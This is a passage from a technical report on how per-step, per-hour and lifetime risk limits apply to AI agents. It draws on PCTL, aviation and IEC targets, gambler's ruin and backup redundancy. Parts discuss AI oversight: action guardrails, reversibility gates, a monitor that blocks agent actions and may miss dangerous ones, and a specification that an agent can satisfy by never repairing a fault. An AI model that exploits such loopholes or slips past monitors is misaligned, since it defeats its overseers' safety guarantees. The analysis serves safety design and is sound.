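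The cap also disappears if loss can be temporary. A lost state is permanent by definition, but a company may well use "recoverable" in a weaker sense, such as "we could restore the servers today". Suppose the backup store is unreachable on any given day with probability 0.001, independently of other days, and each outage ends by the next morning. On each date the system is recoverable in the company's sense with probability 0.999, so it satisfies the date-by-date reading with q = 0.999 forever. But the chance that it has been unrecoverable on at least one day reaches 50% after 693 days and approaches 1. Because being unrecoverable on one day no longer implies being unrecoverable on the next, the probability of being unrecoverable on a single date no longer bounds the probability of ever being unrecoverable.

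Whether this matters depends on what happens during the gap. An unreachable backup does no harm if nothing needs restoring, but it could be disastrous if the agent deletes the customer database during that time.

### The probability outside "always"

The most direct way to limit lifetime loss is to attach the probability to the whole run:

P≥1−ε[G not Lost].

The whole-life reading requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system is never lost, where ε is the tolerated lifetime loss probability. A company that accepts a 5% lifetime risk sets ε to 0.05. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a formula of the same form, P≥1/2[G not a], which requires at least half of all runs to avoid the condition a forever. When loss is permanent, the whole-life reading is equivalent to the date-by-date reading with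 q = 1 − ε.

One can also write the requirement as P≤ε[F Lost], an upper limit on the probability of ever being lost. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) shows that an upper limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after looking finitely many steps ahead in the tree of possible runs. For the server agent and a limit of 5%, the violation appears after 513 operating days, when the accumulated probability of loss first exceeds 5%. An auditor can therefore calculate this from the model without waiting for a loss.

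Katoen and colleagues call a lower limit on the probability of eventually reaching a good state, such as P≥q[F home], a liveness property. No finite stretch of the tree can prove a violation by itself, because recovery might still come later. The auditor also needs to know, for example, that the system can never leave Lost.

Even the choice between "at most" and "less than" matters. Suppose a system's accumulated loss probability approaches 5% over time without reaching it on any finite date. Its lifetime loss probability is exactly 5%, which meets a limit of "at most 5%" but violates "less than 5%". However, an auditor could not demonstrate the violation on any date. Katoen and colleagues therefore classify "at most" limits as safety properties and "less than" limits as neither safety nor liveness properties.

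Auditors can detect a violation from finite evidence, but they can't confirm compliance that way, a limit that Ohlmann and colleagues state for safety formulas in general. A system that has stayed within its 5% for the first thousand days of the calculation may exceed it on the next day, so proving compliance requires an argument about the entire future.

Designers must also find a policy that meets the requirement. For requirements of the form "avoid this state with at least this probability", Ohlmann and colleagues report methods that run in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the model. Nested formulas are much harder. Bordais and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve every case for their class of formulas, which includes the 5-step example, if policies may use both memory and randomness. An algorithm does exist if policies may use memory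 but not randomness. The literature is not quite consistent on PCTL as a whole. Bordais and colleagues describe the problem as undecidable for policies with memory, while Ohlmann and colleagues list the case with memory and randomness as unknown, because the proofs they cite concern slightly richer logics.

A cautious drafter may want both numbers and write

P≥1−ε[G P≥q[F home]],

for example with ε = 0.05 and q = 0.999. It would be easy to take 0.999 for the safety figure. On a Markov chain the guaranteed ceiling on lifetime loss is 5%, and q has no influence on it. A run that enters Lost breaks the inner condition at that moment, so every run that ends in loss is among those that ε excuses, and their total probability is at most ε. To see that no choice of q lowers this ceiling, imagine a system that is lost on its first day with probability ε and otherwise stays home forever. It satisfies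 the formula for every q up to 1, and its lifetime loss probability is exactly ε.

The threshold q can still decide whether a system passes, because it determines which close calls count as violations. Suppose a system gets into trouble at most once, with probability 0.1, and then recovers with probability 0.3. It is lost with probability 0.07, whatever q is. If ε is 0.08 and q is 0.2, the system passes, because only the lost runs count as violations. If q is 0.5, being in trouble is already a violation, so 10% of runs count and the system fails.

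### When the agent can choose not to recover

So far the agent could not choose what happens after a fault. Now, in Fault, it can either run the restoration or leave the fault alone for another day. While the fault remains, the servers run without some of their functions, but nothing gets worse.

An agent that always leaves the fault alone stays in Fault forever after its first fault. The recovery probability r(Fault) is still 0.999, because r is calculated for the best possible policy and the restoration is always available. Every daily check therefore shows that the system could recover with probability 0.999, even though it never does.

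This seems to contradict the proof that a positive q makes recovery certain. The proof, however, requires the chance of getting home under the policy that the agent actually follows, and for this agent that chance is 0. The recovery probability r refers to a policy that nobody is carrying out. Whether the agent passes therefore depends on which policies the inner formula covers:

| Policies that P≥0.999[F home] covers | Chance of getting home from Fault | Result in Fault |
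|---|---|---|
| every possible policy | 0 at worst | fails |
| the best possible policy | 0.999 | passes |
| the agent's own policy, if it waits | 0 | fails |
| the agent's own policy, if it restores | 0.999 | passes |

All of these conventions are in use. In PRISM, a program that checks PCTL formulas, a lower limit on a probability has to hold for all policies, so the program compares the limit with the minimum. Even an agent that always restores would then fail because of a policy it doesn't follow. The PRISM manual page *The P operator* also describes separate queries for the minimum and the maximum over all policies. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has separate formula operators for the maximum and the minimum, and *Łukasiewicz mu-Calculus* (2013) similarly has operators marked "for all" and "there exists".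 A requirement that r(s) be at least q corresponds to the maximum.

Ohlmann et al. and Bordais et al. both point out another problem with nested formulas. When engineers check a given model that contains choices, each probability operator may refer to a different policy. But if they are looking for a policy to install, a single policy has to satisfy all the operators at once, and only this second convention describes one agent over its lifetime.

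Combining the strict reading with r(s) perversely forbids the agent from ever attempting to recover from a fault. If the agent runs the restoration, it enters Lost, where r is 0, with probability 0.001. That possibility violates the requirement that r be at least 0.999 in every state with probability 1. If the agent leaves the fault alone, r stays at 0.999 and the requirement holds.

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition allows the same behaviour. In one proof they use a policy that moves from the home state to another state and stays there. The policy counts as safe if home is accessible from that state, even though the system never goes back by itself. This is reasonable for robots that somebody will eventually recall, but a server agent that runs indefinitely has no recall time unless the company sets one. If an engineer is standing by to order the restoration, the distinction between "could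 recover" and "will recover" may not matter.

The whole-life requirement P≥1−ε[G not Lost] doesn't exclude the waiting agent either, because that agent is never lost and so satisfies it with ε = 0. To exclude the agent, the requirement has to include the inner formula P≥q[F home], evaluated under the agent's own policy. Any q above 0 is enough. By Lévy's law, the system keeps coming home on almost every run that satisfies the inner formula throughout.

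In the server example, however, no policy meets that combined requirement for any ε below 1. An agent that keeps returning home also keeps running restorations, and one of them eventually destroys the system. An agent that stops after restoring the first 30 faults has a lifetime loss probability of about 3%, but it stays in Fault permanently once the next fault occurs.

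## Do existing safety targets limit risk per action, per hour or per lifetime?

Aviation regulators have set numerical limits on the risk of rare disasters since the 1960s, and several other industries do the same. Most of these limits apply per unit of exposure, such as a flight hour or one demand on an emergency system. Multiplying such a limit by the system's lifetime exposure gives the expected number of losses, m. If losses occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−m). A limit per hour therefore caps the lifetime risk only if the number of hours is also limited.

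### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how a manufacturer can show that an airplane's systems are safe enough. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less.

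The figure goes back to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde, and the reasoning had three steps:

1. The authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. It estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the airplane's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together.
3. It assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

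Concorde's own standard limited only the total risk, but nobody can check a total without analysing every system on the airplane together. Dividing the total among 100 failure conditions was a convenience that allowed each one to be checked separately. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European counterpart of the FAA guidance, says the number 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily". An airplane with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

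Suppose an airplane flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90,000 hours in all. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of occurring during that airplane's life. In a fleet of 1,000 such airplanes, the chance that it occurs at least once is 8.6%. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would suffer nine catastrophes on average.

The FAA does not expect that many. It states that the values are not goals for accident rates, and it also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA also defines in words as a condition that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type.

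That definition covers a whole fleet for its whole life but sets no numerical limit, and a failure condition that meets the limit per flight hour does not always satisfy it. With 10,000 of the airplanes above, a condition at the hourly limit would have a 59% chance of occurring at least once, which is hard to call unanticipated. In such cases the FAA gives the definition's wording priority over the number, so meeting 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

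The calculation also depends on maintenance. The FAA's method treats an airplane's life as a sequence of average flights and uses failure rates for parts that are past their early defects and not yet worn out. The manufacturer has to set replacement times for parts whose wear could lead to a catastrophe. Without these replacement times, the risk per flight would rise over the years and the average would be misleading.

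Hidden failures have a separate limit because the probability that one has occurred grows with every flight until someone checks. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a backup component fails unnoticed at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The probability that it has failed by the time of the check is 0.004, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures, even though the probability of the hidden failure combined with the other failure needed for a catastrophe is only 10⁻⁹. Checking every 250 hours would reduce the probability of the hidden failure to the limit. If a company never tests its saved copies, a hidden fault could have occurred at any time since the copy was made.

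The FAA also stops manufacturers from making a risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. If a failure matters only during landing, the manufacturer must calculate its probability per flight and use that number as the probability per hour. Otherwise, the same landing would look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight.

### Per demand or per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits risk per demand or per hour, depending on how often the system has to act. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, it limits the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For one that acts more often, or continuously, it limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The standard has four safety integrity levels. At level 3, the probability must be below 10⁻³ per demand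 or the frequency below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and each level up makes both limits ten times stricter.

The per-demand and per-hour limits differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has 8,760 hours, which is roughly 10,000. At about one demand a year, the two limits permit roughly the same risk. At higher demand rates, the per-demand figure increasingly understates the risk over time, so the standard switches to the per-hour limit.

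In the server example, the restoration procedure fails with probability 0.001 per attempt, which is at the boundary of level 3. But the agent causes about 36 faults a year, so the limit per hour applies. If the agent runs around the clock, a loss probability of 0.0001 per operating day is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets only level 1.

A few targets cover a lifetime. Engineers calibrated the US design code for highway bridges to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over 75 years. Drug regulators generally allow 1.5 micrograms a day of an impurity that can damage DNA, because taking that amount every day for life would add no more than about 1 in 100,000 to a person's risk of cancer. A constant daily limit can bound lifetime risk in this case because human lifespans are limited.

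| Target | Exposure in the target | Example of a lifetime | Chance of at least one failure at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, one catastrophic failure condition | flight hour | one airplane, 90,000 hours | 0.009% |
| FAA, one catastrophic failure condition | flight hour | 1,000 airplanes, 90 million hours | 8.6% |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | demand | one demand a year for 30 years | 3.0% |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | hour | 30 years of continuous operation | 2.6% |
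| US highway bridges | 75 years | one bridge | 0.023% |

### Limits on an agent's next action

Proposals for AI agents often limit risk per action or timestep. In one definition from *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), an agent is safe if, at each timestep, the probability that it makes a dangerous request is at most λ, given that it has made none before. If a dangerous request means irrecoverable loss, λ is a ceiling on the per-step loss probability h_t. The paper recommends this definition for accidental rather than intentional danger and identifies it as the standard hazard rate from reliability engineering. Like any constant ceiling on h_t, it does not bound lifetime risk.

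Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for an agent that does not know which theory of its surroundings is true. The system keeps many theories and assigns each a probability based on its prior plausibility and how well it has predicted the data so far. Before each action, the guardrail calculates the probability of harm under each theory that is still credible. It rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit C.

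Under their main theorem for changing conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set of credible theories at every step, however long the system runs. This requires that the true theory had some probability at the start and that the set is wide enough. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the guardrail never underestimates the harm, so no action that passes has a true harm probability above C.

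But only the accuracy of the ceiling holds for all time, and the agent may still take a new risk of up to C at every action. Over n actions, the guarantee limits the chance of any harm to δ + n·C. The δ is counted once, like the risk that the company's only saved copy is corrupt, while n·C grows with every action. With δ = 0.01 and C = 10⁻⁶, the sum reaches 1 after 990,000 actions, and from then on the guarantee no longer limits the chance of harm.

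Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the device explodes and the episode ends. This is meant to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting. One guardrail was given the true harm probabilities. It allowed almost no explosions when the threshold C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1.

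They address accumulation only in a footnote to this result. If every action carried a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of death over 25 actions would be about 93%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 0.002 per action, and a longer episode would require a lower one.

C alone is a poor guide to the agent's actual risk. The guardrail may be much safer than C implies, because with a wide set of credible theories it overestimated harm and rejected almost every action, which led to few deaths but little reward. With a narrow set, it usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest actions.

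The framework can cover harm that occurs well after an action, because harm can be any event to which the theories assign a probability. A developer could define it as "the system is ever lost after this action". In the paper's worked example, though, harm depends only on the next state.

### Gates without probabilities

Waghmare and Sufi take a different approach and sort each tool call by whether somebody could undo it. They suggest a policy for each of five classes:

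| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing to recover | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent can put back the recorded prior state | act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | a further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | ask each time |
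| R4, irreversible | no recovery or compensation | never act autonomously |

A software gate looks up each call's class before the call runs and treats an unknown call as R4. The classes describe calls that succeed as requested, so they don't account for tool malfunctions or for the 0.001 chance that the server agent's restoration fails. A configuration change with a complete saved copy could be classed as R1, and the agent could then make any number of such changes without asking.

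The gate takes account of what kind of action came earlier, but it doesn't add up risk. Once an agent has read data, a session guard raises to R4 any later call that could send data outside, unless every destination is on an approved list. The budget for R2 is closer to a running total, but it covers the cost of compensation rather than the probability of loss.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and counted 1,904 points at which the guarded system would have asked for approval. At each of these points, safety depends on a person. The replay did not measure how people would respond, but if they wrongly approved an irreversible call once in every 10,000 requests, that risk would accumulate over requests as the probability of failure does over recovery attempts.

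Errors in the labels can also repeat. The registry lists the command that saves a set of changes in Git, a version-control program, as R1. In both tests that ran this command in the middle of a merge, the documented undo restored the files but lost the record of the pending merge. An agent that relies on this undo will probably lose that record every time it undoes a save made during a merge.

### Which proposals name a period?

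Some control engineers state a time horizon. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) sets a minimum probability of staying safe over a stated period and applies it at every time step. The period can be a fixed-length window that moves forward at each step, or the time remaining until a fixed end.

For a system with no end date, a safety target can only cover a moving window. Suppose a company checks every morning that its working server agent has at least a 97.5% chance of surviving the next 250 operating days. The agent passes every morning until it is lost, because its risk over any 250 days is about 2.47%. When a deployment has a fixed end date, the first check covers all of it, so 2.5% is the limit on lifetime risk.

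The definition of guaranteed-safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues does not specify the period that a risk bound must cover. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, pursues this approach, and a project that follows it still has to choose what any bound covers, such as one action, an hour or a system's lifetime. Frontier developers' safety frameworks have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. These thresholds include no probability of harm per hour or per action, so they can't be converted into a lifetime risk.

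### Thirty thousand agents at once

For AI agents, the number of hours can grow very quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of the pace of its internal AI development. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary put the number at over 30,000 in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

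Suppose that each agent caused an irrecoverable loss at the aviation rate, 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, and nobody has measured it. If the number of agents stayed the same all year:

- 30,000 agents × 8,760 hours = 262.8 million agent-hours a year;
- 262.8 million × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.26 expected losses a year;
- 1 − exp(−0.26) ≈ 23% chance of at least one loss in a year.

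Over ten years, the chance of a loss would be 93%. A single agent running all year would have a risk of about 1 in 114,000. The platform builds up nearly three times as many hours in one year as the 1,000 airplanes above fly in thirty. Keeping the chance of a loss to 1% over ten years would require a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour, and rates that low are hard to test for.

A limit per action would allow many more losses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If all of them came from this platform, each agent made roughly 45 decisions an hour. A loss probability of 10⁻⁹ per decision would then mean about one expected loss a month instead of one every four years.

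Anthropic uses a monitor to review each action before it runs. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. This block rate can't replace the assumed rate, because a blocked action would not necessarily have caused a loss, and the count leaves out any dangerous action the monitor missed.

The 23% figure also depends on losses being independent, but agents that share a model may share its flaws. If losses always came in batches of 100, the expected number would still be 0.26 a year, but the chance of any loss in a given year would fall to about 0.26%. A regulator who looked only at that chance would rate this fleet as much safer, although any year with a loss would have at least 100.

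## When can a system run for ever with a positive chance of never being lost?

A system that takes some risk at every step can still have a good chance of lasting forever if its position tends to improve. The standard model is a gambler who bets one dollar at a time. With favourable odds, the gambler may build up so much money that a losing streak is unlikely to exhaust it.

For an AI system, the fortune can stand for the safety margin, meaning the number of further things that can go wrong before the system is lost. Suppose the company running the server agent starts with k intact backups. On each operating day it gains one backup with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, independently of earlier days. The system is lost if the company ever has no backups left.

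### A margin that can grow without limit

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, finds the probability of ruin by considering only the first bet. Let R_k be the probability that a system with k backups is eventually lost. After one day it has either k + 1 or k − 1 backups, so

R_k = p · R_(k+1) + (1 − p) · R_(k−1).

Rearranging gives

R_k − R_(k+1) = ((1 − p)/p) · (R_(k−1) − R_k).

With p = 0.6, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 2/3, so each extra backup reduces the risk by two thirds as much as the one before it. To find the actual values, Sigman lets the gambler stop at some target fortune, adds up the reductions between zero and the target, and then moves the target towards infinity. The result is

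R_k = ((1 − p)/p)^k if p is greater than 1/2, and R_k = 1 otherwise.

With p = 0.6 and no time limit, a company that starts with one backup has a 67% chance of eventually losing the system. The chance is 1.7% if it starts with 10 backups and 0.03% if it starts with 20.

Most of the danger comes early. The system can be lost only on a day that begins with a single backup, and such days become rare because the company gains 0.2 backups a day on average. The probability of being down to one backup after t days is at most 0.98^t. The per-step loss probabilities therefore have a finite sum, which leaves a positive chance that the system is never lost.

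The risk of loss depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With p = 0.51, ten backups would leave a 67% risk of loss, and the company would need just over 100 to reduce it to 1.7%. With p = 0.5, loss is certain from any starting point. Half the systems that start with ten backups would then be lost within about 220 days, but the average time to loss is infinite because a few last for an extremely long time.

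There is also a way to bound the risk without solving for it. Tkachev and Abate use what mathematicians call an excessive function, a non-negative score for each state whose expected value at the next step is never higher than its present value. By Doob's inequality, the probability that such a score ever reaches a given level is at most its present value divided by that level. For the backups, the score (2/3)^k works when p = 0.6, because its expected value on the next day is

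0.6 · (2/3)^(k+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(k−1) = (2/3)^k.

The score equals 1 when no backups are left, so the lifetime loss probability is at most (2/3)^k. This partly answers Fallenstein's complaint that a martingale condition only restates the aim of never failing. An engineer still has to find a suitable score, but can then check it one step at a time.

### The same margin with a ceiling

No company has unlimited storage. If it keeps at most M backups and discards any beyond that, loss is eventually certain, even with p = 0.6. M bad days in a row would use up whatever margin is left, so every new stretch of M days brings at least a 0.4^M chance of loss.

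The wait can be very long, however. Let D_k be the average number of days that the margin takes to fall from k to k − 1. At the ceiling, the company waits for a single bad day, so D_M = 1/0.4 = 2.5. Below the ceiling, a good day first takes the margin up to k + 1, from where it has to fall twice. This gives

D_k = 2.5 + 1.5 · D_(k+1).

Each level therefore takes more than 1.5 times as long as the one above it. The average time to loss from a full margin is the sum over all levels, which is 15 · (1.5^M − 1) − 5M days.

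| Backups at the start | Lifetime loss probability with no ceiling | Average time to loss if the starting number is also the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 74 days |
| 10 | 1.7% | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 0.03% | 136 years |
| 30 | 0.0005% | about 7,900 years |
| 40 | 0.000009% | about 454,000 years |

With a ceiling of 20, the per-step loss probability soon settles at about 1 in 50,000 per operating day, because the margin keeps moving around just below the ceiling and a long run of bad days occasionally occurs. Without a ceiling, the margin tends to leave the danger zone for good, and the per-step loss probability keeps falling.

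How much it matters that loss is eventually certain depends on the time scale. A company with a ceiling of 20 has about a 7% risk of loss over ten years. Raising the ceiling to 40 cuts that risk to around 0.002%, and few companies would worry about what happens after the ten years, even though the lifetime loss probability is still 1.

### Adding copies as time goes on

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, ask how quickly redundancy has to grow. In their model, each copy of something valuable disappears with probability μ in each period, independently of the others. Before the next period begins, the owner replaces the missing copies from any that survive. All N copies disappear in the same period with probability μ^N, so the chance of lasting forever is the product of 1 − μ^N(t) over all periods t, where N(t) is the number of copies in period t.

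Suppose each copy has a 0.1 chance of being lost on any operating day, a deliberately high figure. With five copies, the chance of losing all of them on the same day is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Because that chance never falls, the system is certain to lose all five eventually, with a median time of 69,315 days, or about 190 years. Any other fixed number of copies would also fail eventually.

The number of copies has to keep growing, but it can grow very slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong show that log_a(t) copies are enough if the base a is greater than 1 and less than 1/μ. The reason is that

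μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ),

and the sum of these terms over all t is finite if the exponent is below −1, which is true when a is less than 1/μ. With μ = 0.1, the base has to be below 10. The natural logarithm, with a base of about 2.72, qualifies, and with ln t copies the probability of loss on day t is about t^(−2.3).

This rule would give the company no copies on the first day, because ln 1 is 0. Suppose instead that it starts with five copies and switches to ln t, rounded up, once that exceeds five. It adds a sixth copy on day 149, a seventh on day 404 and an eighth on day 1,097. It has ten copies after about 22 years and would have only 20 after a million years. The daily loss probabilities add up to about 0.18%, so the lifetime loss probability is at most about 0.18%. About four fifths of that total comes from the first 148 days, when the company has only five copies.

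A base of 10 is barely too large. Suppose the company starts with five copies and adds one whenever the number of days it has been operating grows tenfold. Each tenfold stretch then adds the same 0.009% risk of loss, so loss is eventually certain. But reaching a 50% chance of loss would take about 7,700 such stretches, which is far longer than the age of the universe. The rule is therefore adequate for any company, even though it fails the mathematical test for indefinite survival.

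Redundancy helps more when the risk to each copy is already falling. If a single copy disappears with probability 0.1/t on day t, the probabilities add up to infinity, so loss is eventually certain. With two independent copies, the chance of losing both on day t is 0.01/t², and these chances add up to about 1.6% over all days.

### Failures that reach every copy

These results assume independent losses, which Sandberg and Armstrong describe as very hard to achieve in practice. Partial dependence increases the number of copies needed but does not change the conclusion. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the copies always survive or disappear together. If that share is one half, the owner needs about eight copies to match five independent ones, but logarithmic growth in the number of copies is still enough.

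A constant risk to all copies at once is much worse. Suppose each operating day carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing every backup, for example to a faulty clean-up script. The per-step loss probability then never falls below one in a million, however many copies the company has. Eventual loss is again certain, and the median time to it is at most about 1,900 years. If each copy has a loss probability of 0.1, this shared risk is larger than the risk of all copies failing independently from the seventh copy onwards, so further copies reduce the total risk very little.

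Sandberg and Armstrong expect common causes to dominate in practice. Some arise inside the backup system, such as errors in detecting a lost copy or replacing it. They suggest managing the copies with several independent systems, and the number of systems would also grow with the logarithm of time. External causes are harder to remove, and in the very long run matter may become too unstable to store information.

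An AI agent that can write to every backup can also be a common cause of loss, because one mistaken command may damage them all. Keeping a backup in a separate store that the agent can't write to removes this particular risk. Ten more copies wouldn't remove it if the agent could write to those too.

### Sets of states that a system never leaves

A general theorem covers many of these examples. Lost states form an absorbing set, but a set of good states can be absorbing too. Tkachev and Abate ask when a system has any chance of staying forever inside a chosen set of states, which here contains only states that are not lost.

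The theorem requires the set to be compact and the dynamics to be weakly continuous. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary, and every finite set of states in a Markov chain is compact. Weak continuity roughly means that a small change in the present state only slightly changes the odds of what follows. Under these conditions, the probability of staying in the set forever is zero from every state exactly when the set has no non-empty absorbing subset.

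Half of the proof is immediate. If there is a non-empty absorbing subset, a system that starts there never leaves. For the other half:

1. Let A_1 be the states from which the system is certain to stay in the set for at least one more step, A_2 those from which it is certain to stay for two, and so on. Each of these sets contains the next.
2. If none of them is empty, compactness guarantees that some states belong to all of them. Those states form an absorbing subset.
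3. If there is no absorbing subset, then A_m must be empty for some m. From every state, the system therefore has some chance of leaving within m steps.
4. By compactness, that chance can't be arbitrarily close to zero. The probability of staying for m steps is at most some number ρ below 1, wherever the system starts, so the probability of staying for k · m steps is at most ρ^k.

In the server example, the states that are not lost are Normal and Fault. Fault can lead to Lost, so it isn't in A_1. Normal can lead to Fault, so it isn't in A_2, leaving A_2 empty. The system therefore has no chance of lasting forever, which matches the result from the product formula. The same reasoning applies to backups with a ceiling, because every margin from 1 to M can lead to a lower one and finally to zero.

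A system with no limit on its number of backups shows why the theorem requires compactness. The margins 1, 2, 3 and so on have no absorbing subset either, because a long enough run of bad days leads from any of them to zero. Yet with p = 0.6 and ten backups at the start, the system has a 98.3% chance of lasting forever. The theorem doesn't apply here because the set of possible margins is infinite and not compact. The system can keep moving to higher margins, where the chance of loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

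Tkachev and Abate give a similar example with a continuous quantity x that has to stay between −1 and 1. At each step, random noise multiplies x, so the disturbances shrink as x approaches 0 and vanish at 0. The logarithm of the distance from 0 then changes by random steps, like a gambler's fortune. If it tends to fall, the system has a positive chance of staying within the limits forever from any starting point close enough to 0. Otherwise, the system leaves the range with probability 1 from every starting point except 0. An absorbing state therefore doesn't help a system that can't reach it or keep getting closer to it.

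In a finite Markov chain, a run that stays among the good states forever will, with probability 1, end up in an absorbing subset of them. The chance of never being lost is therefore the chance of reaching such a subset before a loss. An engineer can find these subsets by starting with all the good states and repeatedly deleting every state that may lead outside the remaining set, until nothing changes.

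The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) reports an extension to systems in which the agent chooses its actions. In such a system, a set of states is weakly absorbing if some policy keeps the system inside it with probability 1. If the agent can leave a fault unrepaired, the Fault state by itself is weakly absorbing, so recoverability also requires the set to include a home state and the policy to keep returning the system to it.

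Graph searches find these absorbing sets in finite models. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* lists finding them in continuous systems as an open problem. Even when the absorbing set is known, calculating the survival probabilities can take a long time. In an example with two continuous variables, Tkachev and Abate needed 24 hours of computing to find them to within 0.232.

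### What an arbitrarily small leak does

Even if a model provably contains an absorbing set, a small change to the model can remove it. Tkachev and Abate start with any system that has some chance of staying in its safe set forever, and change it slightly. At each step, the new system behaves as before with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, it jumps to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, and some of these jumps land outside the safe set.

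If half of the jumps land outside, the system leaves with probability at least δ/2 at every step, whatever its state, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero for every positive δ. The survival probability of a system that started in an absorbing set drops from 1 to 0, even if δ is one in a trillion. The shared failure that destroys every backup is a leak of this kind.

This is why a small error in the one-step probabilities doesn't guarantee a small error in the lifetime probability. Tkachev and Abate note that if a model is built only from measurements, a negligible change to the model can remove every absorbing subset of a compact safe set. To claim that an absorbing set exists, a developer therefore also needs to know something about how the system works, such as that a physical barrier makes a certain transition impossible.

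The argument is much weaker over a limited period, because a leak of δ per step changes the probability of surviving n steps by at most n · δ. For the server agent, a restoration procedure that never fails has a lifetime loss probability of 0, while one that fails once in a trillion attempts has a lifetime loss probability of 1. No feasible test could tell the two procedures apart, but with about 36 attempts a year, the second one's median time to loss is around 19 billion years.

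### Two routes to a positive chance

By the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, a system can last forever only on runs where its conditional loss probabilities have a finite sum. One way to achieve this is to reach a state from which loss is impossible. Suppose the server agent's engineers have a 0.001 chance each operating day of completing a restoration procedure that cannot fail. Until they do, the system has a 0.0001 chance of being lost each day. The engineers are ten times as likely to finish on a given day as the system is to be lost, so the chance that they finish first is 10/11, or about 91%. After that, the agent can cause faults and recover from them indefinitely. In a finite Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities, reaching states from which loss is impossible is the only way to survive forever.

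The alternative is for the risk of loss at each step to fall fast enough, without ever reaching zero. This requires conditions to keep improving, for example through a growing number of independent copies. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same problem for human civilisation, where the loss is extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Survival again requires the total risk over all time, X, to be finite, and the probability of survival is then exp(−X). If a civilisation stops developing while its risk is still positive, the risk stays at that level, so X is infinite and the civilisation has zero chance of surviving forever.

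Trammell and Aschenbrenner also suggest why the risk might fall. As a society gets richer, it values further consumption less and its future more, so it is willing to spend more on safety. Under some assumptions, the risk first rises with technology and then falls quickly enough for X to be finite. This result depends on people choosing sensible policies, and the model does not show that they will.

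Safety measures can also improve steadily but too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. In one of their examples, technology multiplies the danger by (1 + t)^k at time t, while separate safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total risk X is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If technology advances faster, with k equal to 1.5, the risk at each moment still falls towards zero, but X is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

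## How fast must the per-step limits shrink, and what does that cost?

A company can require the risk to fall instead of waiting for conditions to improve. It replaces the constant threshold with a schedule of per-step risk limits, ε_1, ε_2, ε_3 and so on, fixed in advance. If the limits add up to at most ε and the system stays within all of them, its lifetime loss probability is at most ε.

This follows because the lifetime loss probability is at most the sum of the per-step loss probabilities h_t. That inequality is a case of the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If every h_t stays within its limit, then

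lifetime loss probability ≤ h_1 + h_2 + … ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + … ≤ ε.

The lifetime risk is at most the sum of the per-step risks, however the steps depend on each other, so the company only needs to know the risk of each step to bound it.

### What different schedules allow

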